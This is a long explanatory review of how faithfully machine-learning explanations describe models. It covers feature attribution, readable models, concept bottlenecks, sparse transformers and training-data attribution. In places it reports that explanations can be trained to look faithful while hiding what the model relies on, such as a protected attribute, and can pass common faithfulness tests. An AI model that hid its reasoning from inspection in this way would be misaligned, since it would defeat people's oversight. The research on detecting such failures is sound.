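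Keeping only the features with the highest scores does not solve the problem, because an uninformative feature can score higher than an informative one. In a more general version of the example, the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best weight on $x_2$ is then $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight on $x_1$. If $c$ is 0.8 and $s_1$ is three times $s_2$, the uninformative feature gets a weight 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative one.

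Wilming and colleagues calculated that plain gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all give $x_2$ a nonzero score in this setting. The methods that give it exactly zero use the correlations in the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero for $x_2$. In experiments for an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

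Haufe and colleagues therefore want a feature to count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They argue that people assume this when they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose treatments. Tests that delete a feature and measure the change in the model's performance don't catch the error, because deleting $x_2$ does make the predictions worse.

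But the model does rely on $x_2$. If the instrument that measures it broke, the predictions would go wrong, and an engineer who had seen a score of zero would not know where to look. A score of −3 describes the model more faithfully than 0. Neither score, however, expresses the model's learned assumption that $x_2$ measures the noise in $x_1$. That assumption is about how the two features are related, so a separate score for each feature cannot express it. An experimenter could find it by changing the features together, since adding 1 to both leaves the output unchanged, while adding 1 to $x_2$ alone lowers it by 1.

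The distinction matters for a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex. Haufe's team explains that the model might be using sex as evidence of future performance, or using it to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature. An attribution could look the same in both cases.

One response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a proof that scoring features individually fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for scores that cover whole groups.

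### The same score for opposite behaviour

Even without correlated features, a feature's score may not show how a small change in that feature would affect the prediction. Suppose two models predict risk from heart rate alone (all figures here are invented). In model A, risk rises steadily from 5% at 60 beats per minute to 15% at 100, and keeps rising. In model B, risk rises from 5% at 60 to 20% at 90, then falls, passing 15% at 100. For a patient at 100, with a baseline of 60, integrated gradients gives heart rate a score of +10 percentage points in both models, as does SHAP with the same baseline. Yet a slightly higher heart rate would raise the predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B.

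*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen widely. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

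The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for instance that its output rises with heart rate or that it falls, and looks only at the attribution. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

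$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The proof generalises the heart-rate example. For any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, because one can adjust the model between the input and the baseline until it gets that score.

People commonly use these scores to work out which way to change a feature to get a better outcome, and to check whether a model ignores a feature that it should ignore. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that the scores work for either use. Bilodeau's team cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that the scores alone could not support this conclusion, though it does not imply that the conclusion was false.

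The theorem concerns the worst case, so the team also tested models produced by ordinary training. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

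All these methods do recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. The theorem does not cover features with only two values, such as the asthma entry.

Bilodeau's team recommends defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, they would try random nearby values and see whether any of them changes the output by more than a set amount $\varepsilon$. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the feature varies within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ tries detect a real dependence with probability at least

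$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For an output change of 1%, a feature change of 5% and $L = 1$, five tries are enough for 92%. But the cost grows exponentially when features have to vary together. Testing ten pixels jointly for a watermark takes roughly 20,000 tries to exceed 90%.

### Why the methods disagree

Different methods often give different scores for the same output. In Krishna's interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 22 said they almost always used more than one, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree.

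Scores from different methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, in the logistic regression with an asthma weight of −0.5, three methods give different asthma scores for a patient who does not have asthma. The gradient is −0.5, since adding asthma to her record would lower her predicted log-odds by 0.5. Integrated gradients gives 0 if the baseline is a patient without asthma, because her entry matches the baseline's. If 10% of patients have asthma, the interventional Shapley value is −0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.05, because not having asthma puts her slightly above the average patient. All three scores correctly describe the same learned parameter.

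Some of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured fits this pattern. They compared six methods on a dataset about 4,937 criminal defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input. But methods that measure slopes disagreed strongly with methods that multiply slopes by feature values.

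Different definitions may not explain all the disagreement between methods, since it tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model. On news articles, the team compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each method, and most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of these words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored single pixels.

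The team also showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of cases, people based their choice on a method's theory, its stability or how recently it was published. In another third, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which means they chose for plausibility. Fourteen people said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is.

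*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. This might reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and still both mislead, as SHAP and integrated gradients do in the heart-rate example. Someone who controls a model can also manipulate its attributions to look harmless.

### True of the model, but not of the world

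People often want to use explanations of a model to learn about the world. A hospital might hope to learn what causes pneumonia deaths, or an insurer what drives medical costs. Recent work argues that making explanations more faithful to the model would not be enough to justify conclusions like these.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies surrogates, simple models that people train to imitate a complex one. LIME fits a surrogate around a single input, while Eshbaugh fits one linear surrogate $g$ to a network $f$ over a whole dataset. The linearity score measures how well it imitates the network:

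$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving the network's average output. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92. When the same kind of measure compared predictions with the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate imitated the network well, but it predicted costs less accurately than a simple linear model trained directly on the costs without using the network, which scored 0.78.

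The gap between 0.87 and 0.67 shows that a surrogate can capture most of a network's behaviour and still miss what makes its predictions good. The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 suggests errors in the network or in the fitting, because if the network gave exactly the average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear imitation of it would also be the best linear model of the costs. The result may therefore support weaker conclusions about explanations in general than Eshbaugh draws from it.

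Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that neither accurate predictions nor a faithful explanation shows that a model reaches its outputs by the process that produces the real outcomes. Accurate predictions show that the outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows how the model reaches them.

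DeGrave and others trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted some regions outside the lungs, including the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

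In that case, new data exposed the problem. Oh and Jin then consider a cue that accompanies the disease everywhere anyone can test, perhaps the way staff position sick patients for the X-ray. A model that used the position would make the same predictions on all the available data as one that used signs of disease, so accuracy tests could not tell them apart. A faithful explanation could show which cue each model uses. Deciding whether that cue is part of the disease, however, takes medical knowledge or an experiment, such as imaging sick and healthy patients in the same position.

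A model might give the right answer for every possible input and still compute it by a different mechanism from the one in nature. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of accurate models can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that scientists need independent evidence to confirm them. Their argument is not an objection to using attributions to describe a model, and the X-ray heatmaps did that well.

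### Questions that scores can answer

Feature attribution is easiest to defend when it answers a narrow question, such as what the model would output if this patient's asthma entry changed from 0 to 1 and everything else stayed the same. That question has one answer, which anyone who can run the model twice can find, whereas "How important is asthma?" could mean many things. If several features might stand in for one another, one can change them together.

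For a linear model, the interventional Shapley value gives the exact answer to a question of this kind. It equals the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is how much the model's score would change if the feature moved to that average. Chen's team tested this on real loan data. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average, in the order that the attributions ranked them. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional scores than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because the interventional score measures the same change that the test makes. But it also illustrates the defence's argument that a score is dependable when its definition matches the question.

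The answer still describes the model. Haufe's team warns that an applicant who changes a suppressor variable may get a better prediction without becoming more likely to repay. This matters a lot if the bank uses the answer to advise applicants, but not to someone who only wants to know how the bank's model will respond.

Attributions can also help researchers choose what to test when there are too many features to test them all. DeGrave's team used heatmaps to find a few regions to examine in images with thousands of pixels. Swapping the markers then showed that the networks relied on them, a result that would hold even if the heatmaps had been wrong about everything else.

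## Are models that are built to be readable more faithful?

Feature attributions can misdescribe a model partly because a separate procedure computes them after training. If people could read the model itself, they would not need that procedure. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should therefore use readable models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones.

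### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation simpler than the unreadable model it explains must differ from that model on some inputs, because an explanation that matched the model completely would duplicate it. Afroogh and colleagues later repeated this argument. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for 10% of inputs, and readers usually cannot tell which inputs those are. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

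This holds for an explanation that has to give an output for every input, but a statement that covers less can be entirely true. One of Rudin's examples of a readable model predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
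- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

The statement "This model predicts arrest for everyone with more than three prior offences" is true without exception, although it leaves out much of the model. If the model were unreadable, somebody would have to test even a short statement like this, usually on a sample of inputs.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it computes them. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a linear model could use race to approximate a score that never uses it. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. This objection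 goes further than the first because it applies even when the outputs match perfectly.

Afroogh and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the gap between models and their explanations. They favour readable models where those perform well enough, but their position paper is about other models. For these, they would stop offering explanations to end users and have experts verify and certify the outputs instead. Specialists would still analyse the insides of models, but they wouldn't present the results as explanations of the world. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests showed that it is effective.

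The analogy depends on what the tests can detect. In a clinical trial, researchers give people the drug and observe what happens. The pneumonia network's assumption about asthma would have passed a test on old hospital records, since the records contained the same pattern. Afroogh's team also wants experts to check outputs against established knowledge. Such a check could have exposed the assumption, but only if somebody had thought to compare similar patients with and without asthma.

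### Additive models

With a readable model, a doctor could find the asthma entry without suspecting anything beforehand. A common design for tables of data is the generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

The left side is the same score that logistic regression computes, but the shape of each $f$ can be learned from the data. Caruana's readable pneumonia model was of this kind, with extra terms for pairs of features, each of which people can read as a coloured grid.

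Readers interpret a curve by comparing its height at different values. In an invented example, the curve for age is at 0.2 for a 50-year-old and 1.2 for an 80-year-old. The model adds 1.0 more to the older patient's score, which multiplies her odds of dying by about 2.7. If the 50-year-old's risk is 10%, an otherwise identical 80-year-old's risk is 23%. Unless age also appears in a pair, this curve shows everything the model does with age.

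A doctor who distrusts part of a curve can redraw it. The pneumonia model lowered the predicted risk of patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, which often meant that nobody had ordered the test. If the curve were at −0.4 for a zero and at 0 for a normal measurement, raising the first point to 0 would remove the reduction for untested patients without changing the other curves. But if doctors tend to skip other tests for the same patients, the curves for those tests may contain part of the reduction too, and the doctor would have to find and correct those parts as well.

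The curves are faithful because they show the numbers the model adds up to get its score, so nobody has to estimate each feature's contribution. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) extends this idea to hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two items. In one version, the output splits exactly into one term per source link, and researchers can remove a term without adjusting the rest. In another, they have to rescale the remaining weights after removing a neighbour, so the design affects how directly people can test a contribution, even within one family of models.

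### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She reports that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on tables with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, correcting the data and trying again. The three rules for predicting arrests had error rates similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of these wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake.

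This evidence comes mostly from one researcher's projects. COMPAS is also a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand, although Rudin adds that standard machine learning does not predict re-arrest much better. The pneumonia project of the 1990s is counterevidence, since its neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression. But logistic regression is more rigid than an additive model, so that result does not show that every readable model would have performed worse.

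Good readable models can also be hard to find. The program that produced the three rules looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long even for a fairly small dataset. Rudin's group proved theorems that rule out most lists in advance, and their program then found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

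### Concept bottlenecks

A curve for each pixel of a photograph would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Concept bottleneck models instead predict scores for named concepts, such as "red breast" or "hooked beak", then compute the answer from those scores with a linear layer. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that users can correct a wrong concept score and let the model recompute its answer. According to the same paper, training both stages together gives the most accurate answers, while training them separately on correct labels gives the most accurate concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) warns that a bottleneck may lose accuracy when the task depends on concepts missing from its list.

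A concept score can also contain more information than its name suggests, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model scores "red breast" at 0.91 for one species and 0.87 for another. Both scores mean the concept is present, but the final layer could learn to tell the species apart from the small difference. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts the usual training method, which only requires the concept to be predictable from the model's internal representation of it, with a stricter one. The stricter method also trains the model to make the representation predictable from the concept, which discourages it from storing other information in the representation.

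One can test for leakage by using random words as the concepts. If the model stays accurate, the accuracy can't come from what the concepts mean. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on an earlier method, VLG-CBM, with photographs of 200 bird species. With random words, VLG-CBM was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network while relying on only one or two concepts per prediction. It assigned each concept to certain species and marked it only on images of those species, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning the species. When the team marked every concept across all the images, accuracy fell substantially.

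De Santis's group, from MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, also developed a method that takes its concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions.
2. For each direction, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name for the concept.
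3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the concept is present in up to about 1,000 images. The team includes this step because the name is only a guess about what the direction responds to.
4. They train a new concept layer on these marks, followed by a linear layer that predicts the class.

To limit leakage, the team controls how many concepts contribute to a prediction. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. The team counts how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. For example, contributions of 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 total 10, and the four largest make up 96% of that, so the count is four. The method's count averages five over images and classes, so some predictions use more than five concepts, and the remaining 5% of a decision can be spread over many others. VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, incorrectly described five as the maximum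 per prediction.

| Images | Original network | New method, five concepts on average | Best earlier bottleneck in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

The new method is the most accurate bottleneck in this comparison, but it is still three to seven percentage points less accurate than the original networks, with the largest gap on the medical images. Its explanations can still be useful. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, and the explanation included "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" among the reasons. Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer.

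Leakage remains. On the bird data, real concepts gave better accuracy than random words when predictions used about three to five concepts, but the two were similar from about ten onwards. Even with few concepts, random words did much better than chance. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that only the model's last step is readable. An unreadable network still computes the concept scores, so the "hooked beak" score might respond to something other than beaks.

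These results also don't show that the new model describes the network it came from. The table compares each with the correct answers, not with the other, so the two could make different mistakes for different reasons. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar method that deliberately widens the gap between the new model and the original. A language model scores the candidate concepts, and the method discards those that describe shortcuts, which are cues, such as the background, that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. This may produce a better classifier, but if the original network relied on backgrounds, the filter would remove the concepts that could have revealed it.

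### Explanations that work as a code

Some networks select part of their own input as the explanation. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an explanation can be completely false. The paper studies networks that classify graphs, which are sets of items, called nodes, with connections between them, such as the atoms of a molecule. One component, the extractor, reads the whole graph and selects a small piece as the explanation. Another, the classifier, predicts the label from that piece alone, so the explanation seems bound to be faithful.

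The extractor, however, processes the whole input before selecting part of it for the classifier. In one of the team's datasets, every graph contains some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. An extractor could compare the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier would only have to learn that violet means positive. The network would be right every time, but its explanation would be a node that occurs in every graph, whatever the label. A second network could swap the roles of green and violet and be just as accurate.

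Azzolin and colleagues prove that several published designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way. The proof assumes that every graph contains a suitable node for each class, and that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections. They also deliberately trained networks to do this, using three designs on four datasets. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the explanations closely matched the meaningless ones the team had chosen, and accuracy was usually close to normal. Networks that highlighted background pixels still recognised about 94% or 95% of handwritten digits. A developer could use the same technique to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

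Many faithfulness tests failed to identify these explanations as unfaithful. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, and the explanation is the green node. One common test deletes everything except the explanation. With no red or blue nodes left to compare, the extractor selects green again, the prediction stays the same, and the explanation passes. Azzolin's team proposes keeping the explanation and trying many subsets of the rest. If the test removes three red nodes, blue nodes outnumber red ones three to two, the extractor switches to violet, and the prediction changes, which shows that the green node alone did not determine it.

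This new test rejected about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs, where one older test rejected 3% or fewer. It rejected at least 94% on the digits and a set of molecules. It can wrongly reject a faithful explanation when an altered graph is too unlike the training data, and it cannot detect irrelevant parts added to a genuine explanation. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had already found that an explanation may look faithful by one metric for graph networks and unfaithful by another.

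False explanations also appeared after ordinary training, when nobody had planted them. One design recognised 87% of the digits while highlighting background pixels. A second design highlighted the digits themselves, but on sentences labelled by sentiment it returned the whole sentence as its explanation. The whole sentence passes every test of whether the selected part is enough, but it is useless to a reader as an explanation.

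Leaking concepts and the green node have the same cause. In both, an unreadable component produces the part that people read and can encode the answer in it. Azzolin's team cites similar failures in models that highlight words in a text. An additive model avoids the problem because each curve depends only on a named feature or a named pair, and anyone can plot the whole curve.

### Equally accurate models with different assumptions

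A readable and faithful model still only reveals what that model assumes. Usually there are many others that predict about as well. If $f^*$ is the best available model and $\varepsilon$ is a difference in error too small to matter, they are all the models with

$$\text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon$$

Researchers often call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set can be large partly because features overlap. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ in the data, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ all give the same predictions, though the last seems to treat $x_2$ as evidence against the outcome. Limited data can also make the set large. When a model is right about 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test cases varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so small differences between models may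 not be real.

COMPAS and the three rules show how much two such models can differ. They make errors at similar rates, but according to Rudin, COMPAS does not seem to depend heavily on past offences, while the rules use little besides age and past offences. The rules show only that a model can predict about as well as COMPAS without using a person's economic circumstances. Someone who read only the rules might wrongly conclude that those circumstances have no connection with re-arrest.

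Comparing several good models gives better evidence about the data than examining one. In the pneumonia records, three kinds of readable model all treated asthma as protective, which suggests that the pattern is strong.

None of this matters much to a hospital that uses the readable model itself, since it has read the model that makes its predictions. A hospital that keeps its neural network and reads an additive model trained on the same records is still guessing about the network. But if many models predict equally well, one of them may be simple enough to read. Rudin suggests banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce unreadable models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

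### Sparse language models

This rule would currently have little effect on language models, because the readable designs are far less capable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at OpenAI to build a readable model by removing most of its connections. They trained small transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. At each training step, they kept only the largest parameters and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

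The team then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest group of units, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, a later layer uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

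A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model has learned to assume that a high average means one list is inside another. By reading the circuit, Gao's team predicted that this assumption would fail on long lists, which dilute the average, and that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

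These are favourable cases. The researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some of the units also have other functions elsewhere in the model, and the researchers accept that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some further support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in weight-sparse models each have a meaning that can be stated on its own, which is not true of ordinary models.

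Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They have therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. If the approach worked more widely, it could explain models that people already use, but the sparse model would again be a stand-in, and someone would have to find out where it differs from the original.

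## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

People can read the texts a large language model learned from, even though they cannot read its parameters. Training-data attribution estimates how much a model's behaviour would change if a given example had been absent from its training data. For instance, a doctor could ask which past patients led the pneumonia network to rate an asthmatic woman as low risk.

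The direct way to measure how one patient's record affects a model is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every patient in the pneumonia records would take 14,199 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the influence function, an older statistical tool, to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining.

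### Estimating the effect of one example

Training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong it is, and each of the $n$ examples makes up $1/n$ of that average. The influence function measures how fast the loss on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

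Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, and the formula has three parts:

- $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It shows which way the example pulls the parameters, and how hard.
- $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves. Where it curves sharply, the other examples resist any movement of the parameters, so dividing by $H$ shrinks the effect.
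- $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on the test case.

Removing an example changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-I/n$.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its estimate of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, training settles at 4. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. Giving this example more weight would therefore raise the estimate at a rate of 6, and removing it should change the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining on only 1, 2 and 3 would actually give their mean, 2.

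The error arises because the formula uses the curvature from all four examples. Removing the 10 leaves three examples and lowers the curvature to 3/4, and −1.5 divided by 3/4 gives the correct change of −2. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 numbers, the formula would divide by 10,000 instead of 9,999.

Converting the change in the estimate into a change in test loss can add another error. For a test case of 3, the loss is 0.5 and rises at a rate of 1 as the estimate rises. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5, to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. At the true new mean of 2, the loss is still 0.5.

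The formula works well on larger problems that are equally well-behaved. Koh and Liang tested it on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores for a test image, removed them one at a time, and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. When they trained a model to tell 1s from 7s, some training images of a 7 made it less likely to recognise another 7. A search for the training images most similar to the test image would have missed these.

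### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Retraining without one example can end at quite different parameters for reasons unrelated to that example. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian because it is too large to compute, with a trillion entries for a million parameters.

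Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The results also depended on the test case, and the estimates matched retraining fairly well for some deeper networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For a large network trained on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

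However, retraining was a poor standard for the ImageNet network. Removing one of 1.2 million images has a tiny effect, which extra training could easily hide. When Basu's team trained the network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that much of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining arises because they measure different things. Influence functions start from the trained parameters, whereas retraining usually starts from scratch. In practice, researchers also add a term to the Hessian to make it invertible, which also keeps the parameters close to their trained values. And if training stopped early, retraining includes the effect of further progress on all the other examples.

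Bae's team therefore defined a different target, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and makes it fit one example worse, while penalising any change in its other predictions or its parameters. They then measured how well influence functions predicted the change in test loss under each procedure, using networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Bae's alternative |
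|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures are correlations. Those for retraining are rough because each experiment deleted only 20 random examples, but the last column is much higher for every network tested.

An influence function can thus accurately estimate what it actually measures, and Bae and colleagues show that this is enough to find mislabelled examples. It is less useful for finding where an assumption came from, because that depends on how the model would differ if it were retrained on different data. For the pneumonia network, this means knowing whether it would still have treated asthma as protective if it had been retrained without certain patients.

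### Methods checked against retraining

Other researchers have started from retraining itself. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each test image, they then fitted a linear model that predicts how strongly a network favours the correct answer, given only which training images it received:

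$$g(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

Here $S'$ is the set of images used for training, and $w_i$ estimates how much image $i$ helps with this test image. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs.

The researchers also used the weights to find small groups of training images that strongly affected predictions. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, made newly trained networks give the wrong answer. When the researchers mislabelled the chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough. These results are averages over networks trained in a certain way, so any single network may differ.

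Datamodels need far too many training runs for most uses, so researchers need a way to judge cheaper methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score. It tests whether a method's scores $\tau_i$ predict what happens when networks train on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the data:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[f(S_1), \dots, f(S_m)\big],\ \big[\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_1}\tau_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in S_m}\tau_i\big]\Big)$$

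where $f(S_j)$ is the output of a network trained on subset $S_j$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. Suppose three training examples have scores of 5, 2 and −1. The three possible pairs have totals of 7, 4 and 1, so the method predicts the highest output from a network trained on the first two examples and the lowest from one trained on the last two. If the real outputs come in that order, the LDS is 1. Park's team used 100 random halves of each dataset and averaged the outputs of five networks for each half, to reduce the effect of chance.

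Their own method, TRAK, makes a deep network look like logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for removing an example:

1. Near its trained parameters, treat the network as a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output.
2. Compress the gradients with a random projection, since each has as many entries as the network has parameters.
3. Apply the formula for logistic regression.
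4. Average the scores over several networks trained on different random subsets.

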